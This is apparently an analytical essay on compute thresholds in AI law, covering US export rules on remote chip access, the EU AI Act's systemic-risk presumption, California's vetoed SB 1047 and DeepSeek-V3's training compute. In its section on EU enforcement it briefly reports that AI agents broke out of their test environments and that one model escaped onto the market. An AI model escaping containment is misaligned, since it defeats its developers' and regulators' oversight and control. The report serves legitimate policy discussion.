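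The licence requirement also applies after the chips are sold. A data centre that starts renting to Chinese companies above the threshold needs a licence even if its chips arrived years ago, and data centres already doing so had 90 days to get one. The rule covers controlled chips in any foreign data centre, whoever operates it, which removes much of the incentive to switch to a non-American cloud company.

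Industry lawyers have raised several objections. WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low" and compares it with the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era export rule that BIS never enforced and has now formally rescinded. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) reports that the rule allowed shipments of up to 26,900,000 TPP, or about 1,700 H100s, per recipient each year without a licence. The comparison is fair as a rough guide, although the Diffusion Rule limited yearly shipments to any recipient, while the new threshold limits rented access for companies from particular countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites.

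WilmerHale also doubts that BIS has the legal authority to regulate a service provided by foreign companies. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have granted this authority, but Congress has not passed it. This seems the most serious objection, because BIS can change a threshold more easily than it can obtain new authority.

A third dispute is over whether the October 2023 rule already covered some rentals. BIS now claims that it always did, including when a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and tells companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about such past deals "contestable", and they are hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier advice on cloud services.

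None of these objections has changed the rule yet, and it is open for comment until 19 January 2027. Congress may act on the question of authority first. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers want to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, and that one candidate, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban Chinese remote access to the most advanced chips.

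## The EU AI Act: a compute presumption backed by capability criteria

Executive Order 14110 did not make clear how its capability definition and compute threshold fit together. The EU's AI Act, which negotiators agreed on about six weeks later, is clearer. Its legal test is what a model can do, and training compute above 10^25 FLOP creates a rebuttable presumption that the model meets that test.

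The Act's duties fall on "providers", roughly the companies that develop models and put them on the EU market. Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model also carries "systemic risk", the provider must evaluate it, test it for weaknesses, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. Open-source developers can skip some of the documentation, but Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that this exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. That limit affects large open models such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

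### Article 51 step by step

Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model carries systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks. The Act's preamble (the European Commission's *Recital 111*) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because the test is relative, a model that matched the best in 2023 could be far behind in 2026.

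The article's second paragraph presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. The recital calls compute "one of the relevant approximations" of capability and notes that a model's full abilities may become clearer only after its release.

A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP isn't automatically exempt. A developer whose model matched the best ones with only 8 × 10^24 FLOP would have the same duties as a developer above the threshold. But it would have to recognise for itself that those duties applied, and it would have little reason to check whether they did.

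The Commission can deal with such cases by designating a model, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. It has to find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities. Annex XIII, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters;
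- the quality or size of the training data;
- training compute, or substitutes such as estimated cost, training time or energy use;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images;
- benchmarks and evaluations, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
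- the number of registered end-users.

The annex doesn't weight its criteria, and only the one on business users includes a number. Since "impact" can be enough, the Commission could in principle designate a model just because it is very popular. This discretion makes it risky for a developer to stop just short of 10^25 to avoid designation, and it leaves any developer below the threshold unsure whether its model will be designated. The obvious candidates are capable models that cost little to train, such as DeepSeek-V3, whose estimated training compute is below 10^25.

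### Notification and rebuttal

*Article 52* requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the capability condition or learning that it will. The two weeks can start before training, so a company that commits to a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP may have to notify the Commission months before the model exists. If the company doesn't, the Commission can still designate the model if it finds out.

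The provider can argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof, and if the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model keeps its systemic-risk status. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the provider must base its arguments on the model's capabilities.

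A climate model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would probably not need this procedure, because it isn't general-purpose. A better candidate is an ordinary chatbot trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and released in 2026. It is above the threshold but well behind the best models, so it lacks high-impact capabilities under the recital's definition. Its developer would have difficulty showing that the "exceptionally" condition is met, because many models are now in that position.

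A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new and detailed reasons. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The Commission must also publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, while protecting trade secrets. No list, designation or ruling on a rebuttal appears to be public yet.

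### The negotiations of late 2023

The main dispute was whether the Act should regulate models at all. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the European Parliament and Spain, which was chairing the Council of member states, wanted a tiered approach. "High-impact" foundation models (then the term for large general-purpose models) would face stricter duties, including adversarial testing before release and outside audits afterwards. TIME, however, reported that Parliament largely favoured stricter rules for all foundation models.

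On 9 November, Germany, France and Italy turned against regulating foundation models. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) reports that Parliament's representatives left the meeting two hours early because there was nothing more to discuss. In a joint paper later that month, the three governments argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI and not in the technology itself, according to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*. Euractiv (2023) reported that they wanted developers to follow codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first. In effect, they wanted the binding rules to depend on how AI is used, not on any property of the model.

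Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany had pressed for this, fearing that regulation would put them at a disadvantage against foreign competitors. In a statement published as the talks ended, Hacker (2023) responded by citing a study by The Future Society, a non-profit, that estimated compliance costs at roughly 1% of total development costs, even for models trained with about 10^24 FLOP. That weakens the complaint about cost, although the figure was a forecast because nobody had yet had to comply. The governments' argument about use is harder to dismiss, but a company that builds a product on someone else's model can do little about dangerous capabilities in the model itself.

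According to Taylor Wessing's *Analyse des Durchbruchs beim Trilog des AI Act* (2023), the December deal kept the stricter tier and automatically placed models trained with extremely high computing power in it. Published accounts do not make clear who proposed compute as the measure, or whether anyone proposed 10^26. The result looks like a compromise, since Parliament and Spain got binding duties for the most advanced models, while the compute threshold exempted most developers from those duties.

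After the deal, Commission officials explained the compute threshold by saying that the scientific literature associated it with the most modern models of the time. They denied having particular companies in mind and said the threshold could later go up or down. These statements come from *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, a rough copy of a TechCrunch report on techcom.pages.dev.

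By contrast, the Biden administration had set its threshold at 10^26 a few weeks earlier so that it would cover no model then on the market. GPT-4 exceeded the European threshold but was far below the American one. Had the EU chosen 10^26, the presumption would probably have covered no released model until Grok-3 in February 2025. South Korea nevertheless chose 10^26 later.

Objections continued after the deal. Akin's *Germany, France, and Italy to Agree on Common Position* reports that the German digital minister, Volker Wissing, thought the strict rules for large models would put new entrants at a disadvantage. President Macron said it was "not a good idea" to regulate AI more than countries such as the United States did. Wissing's objection seems weak for most start-ups, which use far less than 10^25 FLOP, but it had some merit for Mistral. In March 2024 Clark argued that many companies,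 probably including Mistral, had already spent more than $10 million on a training run, and predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies than it had expected.

### What the 2025 guidelines added

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model contains no compute threshold, so developers of smaller models couldn't easily tell whether they had any duties. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 addressed this with the joint test based on 10^23 FLOP. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that an earlier draft proposed 10^22 FLOP. That threshold would have extended to models trained with about a thirtieth of GPT-3's compute.

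PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* relates the final figure to the compute typically needed to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. By the standard formula, such a model reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens:

10^23 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13 tokens

This lower threshold of 10^23 is only "indicative". Freshfields explains that a model above it is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow task, such as transcribing speech or sharpening images. Freshfields adds that a model below it can still be general-purpose if it is capable enough across many tasks. The threshold therefore has less legal force than the 10^25 one, which comes from the Act itself and places a formal burden of proof on the provider. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a smaller variant of a model still counts as general-purpose if the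 larger model it came from met the test.

The guidelines drew on work by the Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre. JRC (2025) lists six expert reports, including one on compute thresholds and one on categorising general-purpose models.

### Pressure to raise the threshold

Estimates of how many models now exceed 10^25 FLOP are unreliable. *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026), a summary by the trade site Tech Jack Solutions, reports that Epoch AI counted more than 30 in May 2026, but the same site has also given a figure of 12. The larger number is more plausible and may be too low, since Epoch AI expects around 30 models to exceed 10^26 FLOP, a threshold ten times higher, by the start of 2027.

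The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the Act. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it because it makes computing cheaper.

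In a January 2025 paper, France asked the Commission to update the threshold and the related criteria before the duties began that August (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). By July, Germany had joined France in pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision and a rebuttal mechanism, although Article 52 already contains a basic rebuttal mechanism.

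The two governments have an obvious interest in sparing their own companies, but the Act's wording supports their case. If high-impact capabilities are those of the most advanced models, a compute threshold that matched the best models of 2023 should rise as the largest training runs grow. The risk is that efficiently trained models would then fall outside the presumption, and the Commission would have to find and designate them one by one.

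So far the Commission has kept the compute threshold at 10^25. In February 2026 an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but gave lower priority to the systemic-risk criteria, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). This order is awkward because the Commission will depend more on the capability criteria if it raises the threshold, and those are still only the general list in Annex XIII. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that in April the Commission had still not committed to an update. The amendments that took effect in July did not change the threshold.

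### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers have had duties since 2 August 2025, with a grace period for models already on the market, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models, require changes and, in extreme cases, restrict a model or order its withdrawal. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. The AI Office, the Commission department in charge, was adding 38 staff, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*.

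The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent a second set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In October the Commission was still reviewing replies and had announced no violations or fines.

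The safety requests followed incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments, and the Commission is building secure environments to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* calls this an investigation, but it describes a request for information, which can come before an investigation.

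None of this is known to have involved a dispute over the 10^25 threshold. The open question about coverage is when the Act starts to apply to a model. Some lawyers say it covers only models already on the market, while the agents in these incidents were still in testing. Punto Informatico quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. That reading is hard to reconcile with Article 52, under which a provider may have to notify the Commission before it has trained the model. Punto Informatico expects that the official's reading could lead to the first legal battles between the Commission and the developers.

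## California SB 1047: from compute or capability to compute and cost

When state senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, it covered both models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models trained with less compute that performed as well. From June, it covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations whose training compute also cost more than $100 million. The California Legislature passed the bill on 28 and 29 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

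The developer of a "covered model" would have had to write a safety protocol before training, be able to shut the model down, and assess before release whether it could cause a "critical harm". That meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or something comparably severe. Which developers had these duties depended on the definition of a covered model, which changed repeatedly:

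| Version (2024) | A new model is covered if it has | Line for fine-tuned copies |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | More than 10^26 operations "in 2024", or similar benchmark performance, or similar general capability | None |
| 16 April | More than 10^26 operations, or enough compute to match a 10^26 model of 2024 on common benchmarks | None |
| 5 June | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute | More than 25% of the original model's compute |
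| 20 June | The same, but a state body can reset the compute figure from 2027 | At least 3 × 10^25 operations |
| August | The same | At least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million of compute |

### The benchmark alternative

The February text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) had two capability clauses. One covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform like a model trained with 10^26 operations on the benchmarks commonly used for the best models. The other covered a model that scored lower on a particular benchmark but was of "otherwise similar general capability", so a developer could not avoid the law because of one low score.

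By 16 April, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) had replaced both with a single clause. The clause covered a model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to match or beat a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. The comparison used common benchmarks of general performance.

The alternative clause was meant to cover models powerful enough to cause critical harm even if their developers had needed far fewer than 10^26 operations to train them. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), Wiener defended the 10^26 threshold on the grounds that no existing model was that large and that safety tests on current models already showed "warning signs" of what much larger ones might do. But people had told the committee that the threshold would soon be too high, because developers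 were learning to do more with less compute.

The year in the clause mattered because it fixed the standard at what 10^26 operations could achieve with 2024 methods. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance every nine months, the estimate cited earlier, a developer could reach that standard with about 6 × 10^24 operations after three years and about 4 × 10^23 after six. The six-year figure is slightly more than GPT-3's training compute. At $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100, a run of that size would cost a little over half a million dollars.

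This fixed standard would have covered more and more models until the legislature changed the law, whereas the EU's capability test rises as the best models improve.

The main fear about the capability clause, reported in MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, was that the bill would in time catch smaller models with similar general capability, even ones that did worse on any given benchmark. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained to the Senate committee that there was "little to no certainty" about what the definition meant in practice, and predicted that the thresholds would be obsolete within a year.

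The committee asked who would determine which benchmarks were "commonly used". The bill named no benchmark or passing score and did not specify who would choose them. Also, no publicly released model had yet used 10^26 operations, so developers could not look up the performance they were supposed to compare their own models with and would have had to extrapolate from smaller models.

A state agency could have solved much of this by publishing a list of tests and scores each year. Better drafting would do less to resolve the concern about small models. If a model at the 2024 standard can help someone build a biological weapon, it is just as dangerous when a start-up can train it for half a million dollars. But the clause would have burdened hundreds of small developers with no safety benefit if models at that standard turned out to be harmless. Nobody knew in 2024 which was true, and the clause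 would have covered all of these models anyway.

### June 2024: the cost test replaces capability

Wiener removed the benchmark alternative on 5 June and added the cost test. Transformer's *Wiener* quotes him as saying "We're not looking to cover startups" and reports that he wanted the bill to be "light touch". Start-ups had been pressing him on this. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* describes him facing a sceptical crowd at Y Combinator, the San Francisco start-up accelerator.

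MultiState reports that critics also worried that many models might soon pass the 10^26 compute threshold. The cost test addressed this by exempting developers that reached the threshold cheaply.

The bill also lost its capability-based exemption two weeks later. Early versions had let a developer avoid most duties by determining that its model would have no "hazardous capability". One way to do this was to show that the model would do worse on every relevant benchmark than a model that was plainly safe. The bill first called the exemption a "positive safety determination" and later a "limited duty exemption".

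Developers had to determine before training whether a model qualified for the exemption. The Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, since developers could not test a model that did not exist. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) quoted the complaint and abolished the exemption. It also thought the exemption made little sense in a bill that assumed models above a certain amount of compute are inherently risky. This solved the timing problem, but developers now had the full set of duties for every covered model.

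So after June capability no longer affected who was covered. It mattered only afterwards, when a developer assessed its model for critical harms.

Some supporters thought this had damaged the bill. Thezvi's blog post *SB 1047 Is Weakened* called the new definition "the big flip" and said that it "severely weakens" the bill. That seems right for efficient models. A developer that used 3 × 10^25 operations to match a model trained with 10^26 would have been covered under the April text but exempt under the June text, however dangerous its model was. The Assembly committee, by contrast, considered the amended bill "a strong framework" and presented the cost test as proof that the requirements were not onerous.

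### What $100 million means in compute

Under the cost test, a developer had to make a reasonable estimate of what its training compute would cost at average cloud prices when the run began. Whether the test excluded anybody depended on those prices. An H100 at its 16-bit peak speed and 40% utilisation performs

989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 3,600 ≈ 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP per hour

so a run of 10^26 takes

10^26 ÷ (1.42 × 10^18) ≈ 70 million chip-hours

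and costs exactly $100 million at a price of

$100 million ÷ 70.2 million chip-hours ≈ $1.42 per hour

At prices above $1.42 an hour, any run of more than 10^26 operations costs more than $100 million, so the cost test changes nothing. Below that price, a run needs more than 10^26 operations to reach $100 million, so the effective compute threshold rises as the price falls.

| Price per H100-hour | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | FLOP that $100 million buys | Effective threshold (FLOP) |
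|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $211 million | 4.7 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| $2.00 | $140 million | 7.1 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| $1.42 | $100 million | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| $1.00 | $70 million | 1.4 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.8 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^26 |

The cost test therefore mattered mostly for the future, when it would have kept the bill aimed at companies that could spend $100 million on a single model, however much compute that bought. The bill also adjusted the amount for inflation every year from 2026, so inflation would not have offset the effect of cheaper chips by lowering the threshold in real terms.

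The $100 million cost threshold is a sensible way to protect small companies, but it allows exempt models to become more capable, and potentially more dangerous, over time. If compute prices halve, $100 million buys twice as much compute, and better algorithms also get more capability from each operation.

The break-even price rises with utilisation, from about $1.07 at 30% to about $1.78 at 50%. At $1.40 an hour, a developer with 30% utilisation could therefore be covered while one with 50% was exempt, even if both had trained models with the same number of operations. Keeping utilisation at 40% but training in 8-bit arithmetic would double the break-even price to $2.85, because an H100 is twice as fast at that precision.

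SB 1047 valued compute at market prices, so a company could not lower its counted cost by owning its chips or by renting them at a discount from a cloud provider that had invested in it. Spending on staff, data and buildings did not count.

But "average market price" is vague, because providers charge different rates for a one-hour rental and a three-year contract. For a run of 75 million chip-hours, slightly above 10^26 operations, an average of $1.30 per chip-hour gives $97.5 million and an average of $1.40 gives $105 million. The developer assessed the average itself and had a reason to choose the lower figure. The maximum fine for a developer's first violation was 10% of the same compute cost, but calculated using prices at the time of training.

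### What the state could change from 2027

The Assembly committee also gave a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, the power to update the compute thresholds. In August Wiener dropped the division and moved the task to the existing Government Operations Agency. The final text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* required the agency to issue new figures by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, for both new and fine-tuned models. If the agency missed the first deadline, the old figures would still apply.

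Under the bill, the agency had to set thresholds aimed at models that posed a significant risk of critical harm. It had to consider how much compute developers had used to train models identified as dangerous, along with federal thresholds and the views of industry, academics and the open-source community. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models then had to approve the thresholds.

The agency could not change the dollar amounts, which were adjusted only for inflation. The bill also gave it no power to restore the benchmark alternative or add another capability criterion.

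The committee explained that the threshold of 10^26 operations might turn out too high, because a model trained with 10^25 could one day be capable of critical harm, or too low, because 10^26 models might prove harmless once much larger ones existed. The agency could easily have raised the threshold, but lowering it would have done very little, because a model also had to cost more than $100 million to train. A run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million H100-hours and would cost $100 million only at around $14 an hour. At $2 an hour, a run costs $100 million at about 7 × 10^25 operations, so lowering the threshold below that would have covered no additional models.

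The committee was aware of part of this problem. It noted that the legislature might have to change the cost test itself if the price of a 10^26 run fell below $100 million and such models proved dangerous. But by the committee's own example of a dangerous 10^25 model, the cost threshold was already too high at the time.

### Fine-tuning and the August amendments

A $100 million exemption did little for start-ups that built on other companies' models, because they mostly feared losing access to those models. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reports on an open letter from the AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta, IBM and many start-ups. The alliance argued that a company has little or no control over a model once someone else has downloaded it. If the original developer remained responsible for whatever others did with its model, Meta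 might stop releasing models openly.

The early texts gave this fear some basis, because a modified copy remained a "derivative" of the original however much further training it received. Under the 5 June version, a copy stopped being a derivative once its fine-tuning used more than 25% of the original training compute. The Assembly committee then replaced the percentage with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, above which the company doing the fine-tuning became the developer of a new covered model. The two thresholds are close for an original model trained with exactly 10^26 operations. For a model trained with as much compute as Grok-3, the percentage would have allowed about 1.15 × 10^26 operations of fine-tuning before responsibility passed to the company doing it, nearly four times the fixed threshold.

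Even so, the committee doubted that an original developer could guarantee a model's safety against so much extra training. Leaked figures put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens. The committee compared this with OpenAI's advice that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about 65 million times less data. Someone could therefore remove a model's safeguards with far less compute than any threshold in the bill, and the original developer would still have duties for the altered copy.

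On 15 August Wiener announced a further condition for fine-tuned models, a threshold of $10 million spent on compute for fine-tuning. Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, presents this in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* as permanent protection for open-source developers, since no agency could change the figure. He adds that a company had to reach the whole threshold through its own spending, because an open model it downloaded might already have been fine-tuned by an unknown amount.

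At the prices of the time, the new cost condition hardly mattered. Fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations takes about 21 million H100-hours, which costs more than $10 million at any price above 47 cents an hour. The condition would have become useful if the agency had lowered the compute threshold. At $2 an hour, nobody who fine-tuned with less than about 7 × 10^24 operations could have become a developer under the bill, however low the agency set the threshold.

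The amendment also seems to have introduced a drafting error. The final text counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations *and* cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excludes fine-tuning that cost $10 million or less, which is the most common kind and the kind that worried the Assembly committee. The law firm blog Inside Global Tech described the rule differently, with 3 × 10^25 operations as a minimum for derivatives. A court would probably have looked to the bill's purpose, but a developer could not have been sure of that.

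Other August changes concerned enforcement more than the trigger. They removed the perjury penalty and limited fines on developers to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Wiener said the changes addressed the "core concerns" of Anthropic and others in the industry (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*). The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought the changes weakened the bill but made it more likely to pass the Assembly.

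Wiener had switched the bill from capability to cost ten weeks earlier, so Anthropic deserves little of the credit or blame for that change. The same is true of the Californian Democrats in Congress, including Zoe Lofgren and Nancy Pelosi, who publicly opposed the bill in August.

### The veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), the governor objected largely to how the bill determined which models it covered. He asked whether a law should depend on the cost and number of computations behind a model or on the system's "actual risks". He argued that smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous", so a law on large models could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether anyone used it in a high-risk environment, for critical decisions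 or with sensitive data.

Newsom's point about smaller models is correct, but it is an argument for covering more models, and his veto left California with no such law for models of any size. The bill had earlier included a clause that would have covered smaller models, but it was removed in June because industry feared it would do so. Restoring the clause would have met only part of his objection, since it measured general performance and would have missed a narrow tool like the drug-discovery system MegaSyn. A lower threshold for models trained on biological data, like the one in the executive order, would have addressed the objection more directly, but the bill did not have one.

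His criticism about use is weaker for the harms the bill addressed. A use-based criterion works well for hiring or credit, where a known company uses a system for a known purpose. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen is not working in a regulated "high-risk environment" and will not announce the purpose. thezvi responded similarly to the veto, arguing that restrictions on how people may use a dangerous system are unenforceable once it exists, so the law has to govern how developers build it.

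Newsom's remark about basic functions is also somewhat misleading. The developer's duties concerned mass casualties and comparable harms, and the developer would not have needed a separate safety assessment to use a covered model for summarising emails. But it is fair to say that the developer of a large model with no dangerous abilities would still have had the full set of duties, especially after the Assembly committee removed the exemption.

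Newsom also wanted a framework that keeps pace with the technology and rests on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He did not mention that the agency would have had to update the compute thresholds every year. The bill's fixed dollar amounts would have supported his argument better than anything he cited, because they would have kept the agency from extending the rules to cheaper models even if the evidence justified it.

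Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that the state might have to act without Congress. Wiener responded that the veto left companies building a very powerful technology with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", Legal Dive reported. The following year he introduced SB 53, which kept the compute threshold of 10^26 operations but replaced the cost test with a revenue test.

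## DeepSeek-V3 as evidence against fixed compute thresholds

In December 2024, three months after Newsom's veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a large, general-purpose model rather than the small, specialised kind he had warned about. It performed about as well as the leading chatbots of the time, but its training used far less compute than the European or American thresholds.

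### What DeepSeek trained

The technical report by DeepSeek (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters that trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 has a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which a routing step sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network. Only 37 billion parameters therefore work on any one token, and these are the ones to count when estimating compute:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

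DeepSeek-V3's training compute was about ten times GPT-3's, a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of 10^26 FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters in the compute formula would give about 6 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly place V3 well above the EU threshold.

The hardware figures support the estimate. DeepSeek pre-trained the model for 2.664 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. At 3.3 × 10^24 operations in total, each chip would have averaged about 343 trillion per second, or 35% of its peak speed at 16-bit precision. That is an ordinary utilisation rate, although DeepSeek did much of the work in faster 8-bit arithmetic.

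Later training stages brought the total to 2.788 million chip-hours. Assuming a rental price of $2 an hour, DeepSeek estimated the cost at $5.576 million, about an eighteenth of the cost threshold in SB 1047. Its cluster of 2,048 chips finished pre-training in less than two months and had about 2% of the computing speed above which Biden's order required owners to report a cluster.

DeepSeek's own tests compared V3 with three leading models (scores in per cent):

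| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o (May 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.5 | 88.6 | 87.2 | 88.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 51.1 | 49.9 | 65.0 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 90.2 | 73.8 | 74.6 | 78.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 42.0 | 24.5 | 38.8 | 50.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9 | 17.1 | 38.2 | 28.4 |

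V3 was clearly ahead in mathematics, behind Claude in science and software, and behind both closed models on factual questions. The table leaves out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. V3 therefore matched the best conventional models of that month, but those were no longer the most capable models overall.

### The case against a fixed number

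Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is the most useful comparison, because V3 roughly equalled or beat it on all five tests with less than a tenth of Llama's training compute. The EU AI Act's presumption of systemic risk covers Llama but not V3. Since the Act's underlying criterion is capability, the presumption misclassified at least one of the two.

V3 is weaker evidence against the threshold of 10^26 operations, which the Biden administration had deliberately set above all existing models. But V3 does suggest that this threshold could become outdated quickly. If DeepSeek's compute savings over Llama held at larger scales, a developer could use less than 10^25 operations to match a model trained like Llama with 10^26.

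Hooker (2024) made the general case against fixed compute thresholds five months before V3, in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She calls current thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" and points out that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over a nearby number. Much of her evidence comes from small models that outperform large ones. Aya 23 8B, for example, easily beats BLOOM 176B despite having 4.5% as many parameters. Hooker attributes such results to cleaner training data and better training methods, among other things.

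These comparisons are based on parameter counts, though, and a small model can use a lot of training compute if it trains on enough text. V3 is better evidence because DeepSeek published enough detail to calculate its training compute.

Hooker recommends a threshold that moves automatically with the models released each year, and an index that combines several measures of risk. V3 would also have fallen below a moving threshold based only on compute. An index that included benchmark scores might have covered it, but only after training, too late to impose duties on how the developer trained it.

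JOLT Digest extends the criticism to newer designs such as Griffin, a Google DeepMind architecture that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. The article also warns that thresholds could steer developers towards designs that need less compute, or lead them to stop training early and release worse models to avoid regulation. The first effect is probably small, since compute is already expensive enough that every developer wants to save it.

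### How fast efficiency improves

V3's low training compute looks less surprising when compared with GPT-4's. The estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed every nine months implies that a developer could match GPT-4 after 21 months with about a fifth of its compute. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and used a little less than a sixth. It was also considerably better, and DeepSeek reports that it won about 86% of comparisons against an early version of GPT-4, judged by a later OpenAI model. V3 was therefore ahead of the trend, but the trend already implied a large reduction in compute.

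At the same rate, V3 would have needed about a third less training compute than Llama, which was only five months older. It used more than 90% less, partly because Llama is a dense model, with all 405 billion parameters active for every token.

The nine-month figure also leaves out improvements made after pre-training. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that these can be worth as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute. It suggests setting lower thresholds to leave a safety margin for such improvements.

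### Replies to the critics

The $5.6 million figure excludes DeepSeek's earlier research and experiments. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up less than half of research and development spending on compute at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. If DeepSeek followed the same pattern, V3 cost at least twice the stated amount to develop, and a start-up with $6 million could not have repeated the work. The exclusion also makes it misleading to compare the figure with the cost of developing GPT-4, which OpenAI's chief executive put at "much more" than $100 million.

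The cost of the research that preceded V3 is a good answer to claims that anyone can now build a frontier model cheaply, but it doesn't solve the problem with a compute threshold. The EU's count excludes failed experiments, so V3 would still be below 10^25 FLOP however much research came before it. An expenditure test would include that research.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's essay "lacks nuance" about what compute thresholds are for. They argue that better algorithms are gradual progress, not a way of evading the law. With a given algorithm, a developer that cuts its training compute gets a less capable model. This largely answers JOLT Digest's worry about developers stopping training early, since they would fall behind their rivals. But it doesn't address V3, because the threshold misses an efficient model whatever its developer intended.

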